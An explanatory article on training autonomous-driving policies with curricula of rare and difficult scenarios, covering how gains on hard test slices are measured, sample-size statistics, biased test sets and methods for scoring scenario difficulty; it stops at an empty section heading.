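# Training driving policies on rare and difficult scenarios, and whether it improves their worst-case performance

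## Rare scenarios in driving and how a gain on them is measured

A driving policy is the learned function in an automated vehicle that maps the vehicle's observations to a steering and speed command, or to a planned path for the next few seconds. Developers train such policies on recorded driving, in simulators, or both. Most recorded driving is uneventful. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company. The automated vehicle was the only moving road user in about half of the sample. Other road users moved in another quarter, though not necessarily close enough to affect the vehicle. Training on all of this data equally gives a policy few examples of the situations in which crashes happen.

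The usual remedy is to change what the policy trains on. Developers pick out difficult scenarios (short driving situations, often recorded segments of about ten seconds) and train the policy on them more often than they occur on the road, or they generate new ones in software. A policy's curriculum is the rule for choosing which scenarios it trains on and how often.

Training on rare and difficult scenarios is meant to improve a policy's worst case, which strictly means the one scenario it handles worst. No finite test is certain to include that scenario, so researchers report failure rates on a hard slice, the part of a test set that ranks highest on some measure of difficulty, such as the top 1%. A lower failure rate there is encouraging only if the policy has not got worse on the other 99% and the slice resembles what the vehicle will meet on the road, and both conditions are harder to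 check than they seem.

### Copying and trial and error

In imitation learning, the policy copies an expert, usually a human driver. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to output the action the expert took for each recorded view of the road. The method needs no definition of good driving. But when the policy drives for itself, a small steering error puts the car slightly off the recorded path, in a position the expert never occupied. The policy has no example to follow there, so it errs again and drifts further. Researchers call this covariate shift.

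In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts to collect more reward over time. Because its mistakes include crashes, almost all of this training happens in simulation. The reward is hard to write. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, warn that a policy trained only on a reward may be technically safe but drive unnaturally, or fail to make progress where drivers have to accommodate one another. Their method adds an imitation signal to the reward. The reward penalises only closeness to other vehicles and to the road edge, and the policy learns everything else about how people drive through imitation. They expect the reward to matter most in rare scenarios, where demonstrations are scarce.

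### Open loop, closed loop and the other traffic

There are two ways to test a policy on a recorded scenario. In an open-loop test, the car follows the human driver's recorded path regardless of what the policy outputs, and the score measures how closely the output matched what the human did. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it encounters next.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores can disagree badly. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, trained several versions of one imitation policy with different inputs. In open loop, a version that received the car's own recent motion scored 90.2 out of 100, and a version that received only the car's present position and heading scored 81.1. In closed loop, the first scored 56.5 and the second 86.0. The first version had probably learned to continue whatever the car was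 already doing, which predicts a human driver well but is a poor way to steer a car. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, points out that open-loop tests also cannot show a trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. An open-loop test therefore would not reveal that a policy avoids every collision by creeping along.

Many of the closed-loop results in this field come from nuPlan, a public benchmark. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built it from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Its entrants are called planners, whether they are learned policies or hand-written rules. The score for one scenario multiplies a few pass-or-fail items by a weighted average of items for time to collision, distance covered, speed and comfort. Leaving the drivable area or failing to make progress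 reduces the whole score to zero, and a collision that is the planner's fault either halves it or reduces it to zero.

A closed-loop test must also specify how other road users behave. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested vehicle does. Their behaviour stays human only until the tested vehicle departs from the recording. If it brakes earlier than the human driver did, the replayed car behind will not slow down to avoid hitting it. Lu and colleagues used log replay and kept their segments to ten seconds partly to limit such divergence. The alternative is reactive traffic, in which simulated road users respond to the tested vehicle. In nuPlan, simulated cars keep to the centre of their lanes and follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that speeds a car up towards its desired speed and slows it as the gap to the vehicle in front closes. Pedestrians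 and cyclists still replay the log because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model.

The choice between log replay and reactive traffic can change a planner's score a lot. Cheng and colleagues fed the human driver's recorded path into the simulator as if it were a planner's output. It scored 94.0 under log replay and 75.9 in reactive traffic. Only the surrounding cars behaved differently, so the drop reflects the traffic model at least as much as the driver.

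### Rare, hard and safety-critical

A scenario is rare if it seldom occurs, hard if the policy often fails in it, and safety-critical if failure in it causes harm. These properties overlap, and writing on the subject often treats them as one, but a scenario can have any one of them without the others.

A driving scenario can be rare, safety-critical or hard without being either of the others. A lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade in the opposite carriageway is rare, but a policy that simply keeps its lane will be fine. A pedestrian on a signalled crossing is safety-critical, but the situation is common and a competent policy almost always stops. A parked car blocking the lane is hard but neither rare nor dangerous, since any city driver meets one daily and a planner that fails by waiting behind it harms nobody. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024)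 tested this situation in interPlan, a set of hand-built additions to nuPlan. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that had won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, got past the parked car in one of ten such scenarios, the one with no oncoming traffic.

The three properties are conflated partly for practical reasons. Lu and colleagues wanted to study rare events but found rarity difficult to measure directly, so they used a difficulty score instead, reasoning that challenging scenarios are generally less frequent. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a curriculum built on it trains on hard scenarios, so its results are about hard scenarios, not necessarily rare ones. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, separate the properties. They propose valuing a scenario by a weighted sum with separate terms for its physical risk, the model's uncertainty about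 it, and its distance from the existing training data, and they criticize earlier work for equating long-tail scenarios with valuable ones.

Unlike the other two, hardness depends on which policy is driving. Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, re-estimate it at every round of training, because scenarios the policy failed earlier may now be easy for it. Bronstein and colleagues look for difficulty that is inherent in the scenario and that many different planners would share. The two views lead to quite different curricula.

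### Overall risk as a sum

If we divide driving into scenario types, a policy's overall failure rate is the sum of f × p over all the types, where f is the share of driving that a type makes up and p is the policy's failure rate on it. To account for safety-criticality, we can multiply each term by the harm that a failure of that type causes.

Suppose hard cases make up 1% of driving. Policy A fails on 0.1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. Policy B, trained on a curriculum of difficult scenarios, fails on 0.15% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones.

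- Policy A: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%
- Policy B: 0.99 × 0.15% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.1985%

The curriculum halved failures in hard scenarios but left total failures unchanged. Easy scenarios are 99 times as common, so a rise of 0.05 percentage points in their failure rate was enough to cancel the gain.

The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed share of hard cases. With the same four failure rates the totals come out as follows.

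| Hard cases as a share of driving | Policy A, overall failure rate | Policy B, overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.110% | 0.155% |
| 1% | 0.199% | 0.1985% |
| 5% | 0.595% | 0.393% |

So B is 41% worse than A in one setting and a third better in another, although neither policy has changed. The comparison also depends on how much harm each failure does. If a failure in a hard case does three times the damage of a failure in an easy one, B comes out about 25% ahead even at the 1% share. If a paper reports only a hard-slice result, without frequencies or figures for ordinary driving, readers can't tell which row applies.

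Such reversals occur between real planners. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tests planners on two sets of 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's public motion dataset, one sampled at random and one selected for heavy interaction between road users. Against IDM traffic, a policy trained with reinforcement learning scored 46.7 on the interactive set, while PDM-Closed scored 24.0. On the random set, PDM-Closed led by 63.7 to 58.8. The learned policy drives assertively, which helps at contested junctions but not on quiet streets.

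### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) named the underlying problem and formulated it mathematically in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Their argument starts with how a neural network trains. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would improve the result. It then moves the parameters along the average gradient, which is noisy because it is estimated from a sample.

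Suppose dangerous events occur with probability p, and ordinary examples add noise to the gradient but contribute nothing on average. Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient estimate, which averages over the whole batch, with one that keeps the dangerous examples and sets all the others to zero. Both are correct on average. If the typical squared size of a gradient is the same for dangerous and ordinary examples, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 1/p times that of the other. This is a factor of at least a hundred for events that make up 1% of the data, and at least a million for one-in-a-million events. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential in the rarity because they define rarity as a logarithm of the probability. In terms of the probability itself, the factor 1/p grows tenfold when an event becomes ten times rarer.

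Rare scenarios are also missing from most training batches. If a scenario occurs once in 10,000 segments and a batch holds 256, it will appear about once in 39 batches. As a policy improves, its failures become rarer, so there are fewer of them to learn from. Liu and Feng add that in the perception tasks of automated vehicles, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, whereas standard rebalancing methods handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

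The theorem seems to justify training on dangerous events alone only where its first assumption holds. Liu and Feng illustrate that assumption with a network that learns to steer surrounding cars into conflicts with the vehicle under test, a task in which uneventful stretches teach almost nothing. A driving policy, however, learns from uneventful stretches how to hold a lane and follow a route. When Bronstein and colleagues trained a policy only on the most difficult tenth of their data, it got worse at both in the easiest scenarios. Curricula therefore differ in how much ordinary driving they keep, and some rescale each example's contribution so that the objective is still that of natural driving.

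Rarity makes testing difficult for the same reason. Failures provide the useful information, and a good policy produces few of them. Liu and Feng estimate that establishing the safety of an automated vehicle in ordinary traffic takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### How many test runs a comparison needs

Simulation is cheaper than mileage, but the statistics are no more forgiving. Suppose two policies have true failure rates p₁ and p₂, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of announcing one that does not exist. The standard approximation for the number of test runs per policy is

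n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The difference between the rates enters as a square, so small differences are very expensive.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Test runs per policy |
|---|---|
| 1% and 0.8% | about 35,000 |
| 5% and 4% | about 6,700 |
| 10% and 5% (hard cases of policies A and B) | about 430 |
| 0.1% and 0.15% (easy cases of policies A and B) | about 78,000 |

The first two rows both describe an improvement of one fifth. On a hard slice, where failures are more common, detecting it takes roughly a fifth as many runs, which is a sound reason to test on hard slices. Collecting 6,700 cases of a kind that makes up 1% of driving means searching about 670,000 recorded segments, but searching is much less work than simulating. The last two rows show that a study with 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy test cases would almost certainly detect that policy B had halved its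 failures on the hard cases, but would very probably miss the loss on easy driving that cancels the gain. This asymmetry will favour curricula in any study whose two test sets are similar in size.

Published test sets are mostly small by this measure. interPlan has 80 scenarios, and with 80 runs per policy, a failure rate of 10% can be reliably distinguished from a higher one only if the higher one is at least about 27%. The two sets of Distelzweig and colleagues have 1,000 scenarios each, nuPlan's common validation set (Val14) has 1,118, and the top-1% slice of Lu and colleagues has about 1,200. With 1,000 runs, a failure rate of 5% can be reliably distinguished from a lower one only if the lower one is about 2.6% or less. On interPlan, the reinforcement-learned policy of Distelzweig and colleagues is therefore best read as tied with PDM-Closed, though they write that it surpasses PDM-Closed.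 It scores 42.1 against 41.7, but PDM-Closed is ahead by 1.25 points on the collision item, which is the weight of a single scenario in 80.

The formula assumes that each policy is tested on its own random draw of scenarios. Researchers nearly always test both policies on the same scenarios, and then only those where one policy fails and the other succeeds help show which is better. If the better policy fails only where the worse one also fails, about 3,900 shared scenarios are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.8% one. In practice, each policy fails on some scenarios that the other handles, so the number needed lies between 3,900 and the formula's figure.

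The same curriculum produces a different policy each time training restarts with new random numbers. Bronstein and colleagues trained every variant ten times. For their policy trained on all the data, they report a collision rate of 1.46% with a standard error of 0.09, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 0.3 percentage points between training runs. With only one run per variant, a 20% improvement could therefore appear by chance. Lu and colleagues used three runs per variant.

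### From held-out cases to the road

A driving policy can improve on the hard cases in its training curriculum without improving on others. The ultimate goal is transfer, which means improvement on scenarios, simulators or roads outside the curriculum. Evidence of transfer comes from increasingly demanding tests.

The least demanding test uses held-out recordings from the same fleet, city and simulator as the training data. Even here, the data must be split carefully. Lu and colleagues put all the trajectories that one vehicle recorded on one day into the same partition, so that no test scenario would be a near-copy of a training scenario. Bronstein and colleagues took their test segments from a different period than their training segments.

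A harder test changes the behaviour of the other road users. Policies trained against adversarial traffic, in which simulated road users try to make the policy fail, should therefore be tested against an adversary of a different design. Testing a policy only against the ​traffic it trained with can hide failures, as Distelzweig and colleagues found with self-play, in which a single policy controls every vehicle in the scene. The policy became used to driving among copies of itself. Its collision rate against those copies fell close to zero, but against IDM cars the rate was at least ten times higher and showed no steady improvement over 100 billion training steps. Distelzweig and colleagues credit GigaFlow, a larger self-play system whose simulated drivers vary in style, with narrowing this gap, though it required 1.6 billion simulated kilometres of driving.

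Switching from log replay to reactive traffic is a similar change, and it lowers many planners' scores. *MDG* (2025) lists Diffusion Planner, an imitation-based system, at 89.9 on Val14 under log replay and 82.8 in reactive traffic. PDM-Closed drops only from 92.8 to 92.1. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced a reinforcement learning planner that scores 91.3 and 90.6, attributes the drop to imitation planners being trained only on non-reactive traffic. That may be right, but the human path also lost 18 points in the same switch, and it involved no training. PDM-Closed also has an advantage in reactive traffic because it chooses among manoeuvres generated with the IDM formula, which also controls the cars around it.

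Test results therefore depend on how realistically the simulated traffic reacts. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars with cars controlled by a model trained on recorded traffic, then tested Diffusion Planner on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios. The tested vehicle's collision rate was 1.45%, compared with 2.33% among IDM cars and 1.53% under log replay. This suggests that some crashes in standard reactive tests are artefacts of IDM cars reacting only to the vehicle in front.

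The next check is to use another test suite or another simulator. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) ran eight planners through several suites within CARLA, a simulator with rendered graphics. Diffusion Planner scored 71.7 on short routes through one simulated town and 33.3 on long routes through the same town. Because changing the route length within one simulator can halve a score, it is useful to check whether results agree across two simulators. Within nuPlan, PDM-Closed scored 92 on common scenarios and 42 on the hand-built scenarios of interPlan. Distelzweig and colleagues report a larger drop for Diffusion Planner, from 82.8 to 25.8.

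The last step in measuring a gain is to test the policy in a physical vehicle among people whose behaviour is not scripted. Few studies come close to this. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further than most, reporting fewer safety violations on new simulated routes, on Waymo recordings and with hidden hazards in CARLA. However, its real-world trial used a mobile robot, which provides little evidence of how a car would perform at 50 kilometres an hour.

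### Circular tests

Using the same difficulty score to select both the training cases and the test cases can also make a gain look larger than it is, and increasing the sample size doesn't fix this.

Lu and colleagues rank recorded segments with a Waymo model that predicts whether a planner would have a collision or near-miss there. They train on the top 10% of that ranking and report their headline result on the top 1%. A better result there shows that the policy has improved on the segments the model ranks as most dangerous. Dangerous segments that the model wrongly rates as easy are scarce in both the training and test data, so a policy could get worse at them without affecting the reported result. Testing on new recordings does not fix this, since the same model selects them. Bronstein and colleagues also used a score of this kind to select both training and test segments, but they ran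 a second test on 20,000 segments sampled uniformly from the logs, which can detect such a decline.

Choosing test scenarios by one planner's failures also biases comparisons against that planner. To build Test14-hard, a hard test set for nuPlan, Cheng and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type on which it did worst. If two equally good planners each fail on a fifth of all scenarios, independently of each other, and a test set keeps only the scenarios that the first one fails, then the first fails on the whole set while the second still fails on a fifth of it. Distelzweig and colleagues object to Test14-hard because of this bias. Its scenarios are probably also more demanding in general, since the replayed human path loses about eight points on this set under log replay. Even so, comparisons with PDM-Closed on Test14-hard are unfair to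 PDM-Closed.

Distelzweig and colleagues score how interactive a scenario is from the recorded paths alone, without using any planner's failures. They use features such as how many other vehicles cross the car's path and how long the car spends within three seconds of a collision. They also halve the score of any scenario in which the car can reach its goal without turning or changing lanes. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes by design, so part of its poor performance on the interactive set comes from this selection rule.

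## How a scenario is scored as difficult

A difficulty score estimates how likely a scenario is to end in failure, or how much a policy can learn from it. Developers use these scores to rank training scenarios and sometimes test scenarios. A score can come from recorded movement alone, from a network trained on past failures, or from the current results of the policy being trained. Which scenarios score as difficult often depends on the method.

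### Physical measures

The oldest scores come from research on road accidents. One of them, time to collision, is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept the same speed and direction. For a car following another vehicle, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and gaining on it at 5 metres per second is 4 seconds from a collision. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the measure to Hayward in 1972 and describes it as the most widely used measure of its kind. To score a whole segment, developers can take the lowest value in it or add up the time the value is below a threshold.

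Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that the measure works well when one car follows another and much less well elsewhere. If the predicted movements never coincide, the result is infinity. The paths of two cars may cross at a junction, but a simple prediction treats each car as a point moving at constant speed, and two points rarely reach the same spot at the same instant. Two cars that would miss each other by half a second therefore count as being in no danger. Giving the cars their real length and width helps, as does predicting several possible movements for each.

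Even in a single lane, time to collision is an incomplete measure of danger. It is infinite for a driver who tailgates at exactly the speed of the car in front. Time headway, the time a car needs to reach the present position of the car in front, covers that case. At 30 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, it is half a second. Time to collision also does not measure how hard the driver would have to brake. A car closing at 5 m/s from 10 metres away and a car closing at 20 m/s from 40 metres away are both 2 seconds from impact. If the vehicle in front holds its speed, the deceleration needed is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, which is a gentle 1.25 m/s² for the first car and a hard 5 m/s² for the second.

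Post-encroachment time is better suited to junctions. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the other entering it. If a turning car clears the area 10 seconds into a recording and an oncoming car enters it at 11.2 seconds, the value is 1.2 seconds. The calculation involves no prediction, but it needs the whole recording and misses conflicts that braking resolved. If an oncoming driver makes an emergency stop and then waits, the post-encroachment time will be long even though the cars nearly crashed.

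Scoring scenarios by hard braking, meaning deceleration beyond a chosen threshold, catches that emergency stop. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) interprets hard braking as an evasive manoeuvre and uses it to estimate the crash risk of road segments, because braking data is far more plentiful than crash reports. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight signalised junctions, which found a strong correlation, particularly for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. However, this evidence is about places rather than individual scenarios. A road where many drivers brake hard probably has more crashes, but any one hard stop may only mean that a driver noticed a red light late. Hard braking also misses cases where the driver never notices a hazard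 and so doesn't brake at all.

The most extreme readings may also be faulty. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) used data from more than 700,000 connected vehicles and discarded the top 1% of events by g-force because they could come from measurement errors or broken devices. A curriculum that selected the top 1% of events by g-force would train on the ones this paper discarded.

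Traffic density is the simplest score, usually a count of the vehicles in the scene. It does not distinguish a stationary queue from a busy roundabout. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) instead counts how often the recorded path of the automated vehicle crosses the paths of others, and keeps the top 200 of 10,000 scenarios for testing. This removes most queues, but two cars that pass through the same point several seconds apart still count as a crossing.

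All of these measures describe what happened when the recorded driver was driving. If that driver saw a ball roll into the road and slowed down early, the recording contains no hard braking and no short time to collision, though a less attentive policy might have hit the child running after the ball. To find such cases, developers need to know what would happen if a different policy drove in the same situation.

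### Waymo's difficulty model

Waymo has this information because its engineers routinely simulate new planners on recorded driving. Bronstein and colleagues used the results of those simulations to train a network that scores a segment without another simulation. They built it in four steps.

1. They drew two top-down images of each recorded segment. One shows the path of the recording vehicle. The other shows the lanes, crosswalks and stop signs, together with the paths of other road users.
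2. An image network converted each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar segments close together. They trained it contrastively, which here means that it had to tell whether two images came from the same segment. To do this, the network has to encode which paths fit which surroundings, and nobody has to label the images by hand.
3. They collected the outcomes of simulations with several planners in several regions. A segment counted as positive if the planner was responsible for a collision or near-miss. The training set had 5,600 positives and 80,000 negatives.
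4. A small network learned to map the embedding to a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for segments that resemble the positives.

Read as a probability, the score greatly overstates the risk of a collision or near-miss. These events are so rare in the simulations that Bronstein and colleagues cut the number of negative examples by several orders of magnitude, after which positives made up 6.5% of the data. If they had kept one negative in 1,000, the odds implied by a score would be 1,000 times too high, so a score of 0.5 would mean a true risk of about 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 a risk of about 0.9%. They did not calibrate the scores because fitting them to such a small base rate is numerically unstable.

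Calibration would not change the order of the segments, so Bronstein and colleagues divided them by rank into ten groups of equal size. The method still depends partly on the score values, although they say it does not, because two of their curricula set how often to sample each group by its average score or its range of scores. Both curricula would change if Waymo had kept a different number of negatives. Scores in the top group also vary widely, from 0.407 to 0.939, a wider range than in the other nine groups combined.

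The scores carried over to a planner absent from the difficulty model's training data, an imitation policy trained on data recorded more than six months later. The policy's collision rate rose with the difficulty score. Its rates of leaving the route and the road also rose, though less steadily, even though the difficulty model had not been trained on either. A curriculum that sampled each tenth of the difficulty ranking according to the policy's own training loss provided a further check. At its stronger setting, the curriculum soon drew at least 75% of its samples from the hardest tenth.

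The model probably transfers to the new policy because its input includes the segment but not the planner's identity. The other planners' results dilute any one planner's peculiar weakness, so the scores mainly reflect difficulty that the planners share. But the new policy came from the same company and drove on data from the same fleet, so the result does not show that the scores would suit a camera-based policy that crashes because it fails to detect a cyclist.

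Different planners may struggle with the same segments partly because those segments have more traffic. For a separate test, Bronstein and colleagues took equal numbers of segments from each tenth of the difficulty ranking and kept those with at least eight other vehicles that a simulated driver could control. The hardest tenth supplied 25.6% of the segments they kept, and the easiest supplied 0.8%. They acknowledge that a simple rule for removing near-empty scenes might replace the model, though they could not judge in advance how well the rule would work. They also list factors that the labels leave out, including traffic violations, discomfort and collision severity.

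### Scores relative to the current policy

A fixed score stays the same even after a policy has mastered the scenario. The most direct remedy is to run the policy on the scenario and measure its failure rate, 1 − p, where p is its success rate. Doing this for a whole library at every round of training takes a lot of compute, so Niu and colleagues run the policy on a random sample, record which scenarios end in an accident, and train a small network to predict accidents in the rest. They then sample each scenario in proportion to its predicted probability of an accident.

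Learnability instead favours scenarios that the policy sometimes solves. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) follow earlier work in defining it as p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a scenario. They reason that p is the chance that an attempt gives the policy a success to learn from, and 1 − p is its room for improvement, so the product is the expected improvement. This product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, and it is highest when the policy succeeds half the time.

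Suppose a policy merges successfully from a short slip road into dense traffic in 2% of attempts, completes a left turn across oncoming cars in 50%, and stops for a pedestrian at a crossing in 98%.

| Scenario | Success rate p | Failure rate 1 − p | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 |
| Left turn | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Crossing | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0196 |

The merge ranks first by failure rate, while the left turn ranks first by learnability, with the other two scenarios tied. A curriculum that sampled scenarios in proportion to failure rate would spend 65% of training on the merge and 33% on the left turn. Sampling in proportion to learnability would give the left turn 86% and the merge 7%. The argument for learnability is that a policy that almost never completes the merge has few successes to reinforce, and may learn it sooner by practising something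 easier. A safety engineer may well still object to giving a manoeuvre that nearly always fails the same score as one that nearly always succeeds.

The two scores rank scenarios more similarly than they appear to in the table. Above a success rate of one half, learnability and failure rate both fall as success rises, so they put the scenarios in the same order. The rankings differ only over scenarios that the policy fails more often than not. These are a small minority for a competent policy, but they make up the hard slice.

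Learnability is also hard to measure when the success rate is close to 0 or 1. With ten runs per scenario, the merge would produce ten failures 82% of the time, and the crossing would produce ten successes equally often. Either result gives an estimated learnability of zero, so a curriculum that keeps only the highest-scoring scenarios would drop the scenario. The justification by Rutherford and colleagues also assumes that the policy is rewarded only for reaching the goal. If the reward also counts distance covered, a policy can learn from a run that ends in failure.

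In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) apply learnability to self-play, defining p as the share of vehicles in the scene that reach their goals. One failure among two vehicles gives a learnability of 0.25, and one failure among twenty gives 0.0475. As training progressed, this score increasingly favoured scenes with few vehicles. It can also be high when behaviour is consistent, since a scene in which the same one of two cars fails every time gets the maximum score. Their simulator lets a car collide, drive on and still reach its goal, so they added a stricter version that counts only collision-free, on-road arrivals as successes.

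### Regret and its estimates

Regret is the gap between the best return achievable in a scenario and the return the current policy gets. Return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a perfect policy would always succeed, regret is the failure rate. When success is impossible, a policy fails every time, but its regret is zero because no policy could do better. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that a scenario generator rewarded for regret therefore gets no reward for producing unsolvable scenarios.

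Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for each scenario, which nobody has. Jiang and colleagues proposed two estimates. Both use the value function V, a network's prediction of the return still to come from the current observation o. The temporal-difference error measures how far one step of driving turned out better or worse than predicted:

δₜ = Rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Positive value loss adds up the errors from each step onwards, sets negative totals to zero, and averages over the T steps of the run:

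Positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0)

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later errors lose weight. The score is high when a run goes better than predicted, on the theory that the policy has just done something it can't yet do reliably. But the predictions estimate how well the current policy will do, not the best possible one, so a scenario scores zero if the policy always fails it and correctly predicts failure, even if a solution exists.

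The maximum Monte Carlo estimate replaces part of that calculation with the highest return the policy has ever achieved in the scenario, R_max:

Maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

If success on the left turn in the table earns a reward of 1 and discounting is ignored, R_max is 1 and an accurate V is 0.5 at the start. The estimated regret there is then 0.5, which is correct. If V wrongly predicts 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.1. If the policy has never succeeded, R_max is 0 and the estimate is about zero, the same as for an impossible scenario.

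Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly over the range of success rates. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate, so it tended to favour levels the robot could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high priority to solved levels. The researchers suspect that the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees only part of its surroundings predicts its return poorly.

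Estimates of regret may work better in driving simulators with a lot of data. Koprulu and colleagues found that the estimates they tested agreed more closely with one another as the number of training scenarios grew from 1,000 to 80,000, which they attribute to better value predictions. They consider maximum Monte Carlo the most reliable. However, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that both estimates worked for choosing among existing scenarios but performed poorly when a generator optimised for them directly. This is probably because direct optimisation favours scenarios where the estimate is most wrong. *PACE* (2026) adds that estimates based on complete runs avoid the value function's bias but have high variance and need more computation.

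### Rarity and verbal diagnosis

None of the scores so far measures rarity. One way to measure it is to place examples in an embedding and look for those with few neighbours. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) does this for objects that a vehicle's sensors detect. It takes the features that a trained detector computes for each object and uses a normalizing flow, a type of network, to estimate how probable they are. Objects whose features have low probability count as rare. The method treats hardness separately, because a detector can be uncertain about an ordinary object. It filters hard examples out of those on which several models disagree.

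*Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) combines outliers of this kind with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and can relate an object to a named concept. The rare objects it found in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, included construction vehicles, motorcycles and bicycles. Rarity depends on the dataset, and the same method would probably not select bicycles in recordings from a city where they are common. Both methods find objects that a perception system should learn to recognise, but a policy does not necessarily drive badly around them, and an outlier can also be a corrupted recording.

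Vision-language models can also describe a failure after it happens. *CurricuVLM* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a system that generates training scenarios, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o key frames from each unsafe event in simulation. GPT-4o describes the type of violation, the positions of the vehicles and the likely cause. It then uses the descriptions from a batch of events to diagnose a recurring weakness. In one example, the diagnosis is that the policy keeps too little distance and reacts late when neighbouring cars merge into its lane.

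Such a diagnosis is easier for an engineer to use than a score of 0.57, but the generator uses only the critical area to create training scenarios, which is the direction the danger came from (front, behind, left or right). The explanation may also be wrong, because images of a late reaction don't show whether the policy failed to predict the merge or predicted it and braked too weakly. The two failures need different training.

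### Faults that pass for difficulty

A scenario can get a high score for reasons unrelated to driving skill, most clearly when it is unsolvable. Under a score based on failure rate, unsolvable scenarios stay at the top of the ranking however long the policy trains, and a curriculum like that of Niu and colleagues would keep sampling them. Regret and learnability avoid this, but their practical estimates also give a score near zero to solvable scenarios that have never been solved. The recorded vehicle getting through a recorded scenario is evidence that a solution exists, but generated scenarios have no such evidence.

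Errors in maps, tracking or simulation can make a successful recorded drive look like a failure. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) lists results for the recorded drives in Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's public recordings. The recorded vehicle registers as off the road in 0.32% of scenarios and as moving in a physically infeasible way in 4.33%. A real car may occasionally leave the mapped road, but the physically infeasible motion must be an error. If a difficulty score ranked all the off-road scenarios at the top, they would fill about a third of the hardest 1%, so even this small share can matter when a policy is trained on the hardest scenarios.

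It is hard to tell from a policy's failures how many scenarios are unsolvable. *GPUDrive* (2024), which introduced a fast simulator for the same recordings, estimated that policies could reach at most about 98% of goals because mislabelled road edges made the rest inaccessible. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reported that its policies reached 99.81% of goals on 10,000 held-out scenarios from the same dataset. The cars left the road in only 0.31% of cases, so they cannot have reached most of the supposedly blocked goals by driving through the edges. Either the data had improved or the original estimate was too pessimistic. A developer who had discarded the hardest 2% as unsolvable might have lost useful training scenarios.

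Crashes caused by others raise a similar problem. If a score counts every accident, a scenario can be rated as hard because of a rear-end crash that only happened because of log replay. Niu and colleagues count any accident involving the tested vehicle, whereas Bronstein and colleagues count only those for which the planner was responsible. The stricter rule removes many artefacts, but it also removes cases that a policy needs to practise, in which another driver was at fault but a defensive driver would have avoided the crash.

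Some hazards don't affect the score. The images in Waymo's model show only mapped features and tracked road users, so black ice or a fire hose across the lane wouldn't change the score unless traffic moved differently around it. Scores based on the policy's own failures cover only hazards that the simulator can reproduce, and verbal diagnosis has the same limit because it starts from those failures. An embedding could in principle flag an unfamiliar scene without a crash, but only if training has made it sensitive to what is unusual about the scene.

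## How oversampling changes what the policy learns

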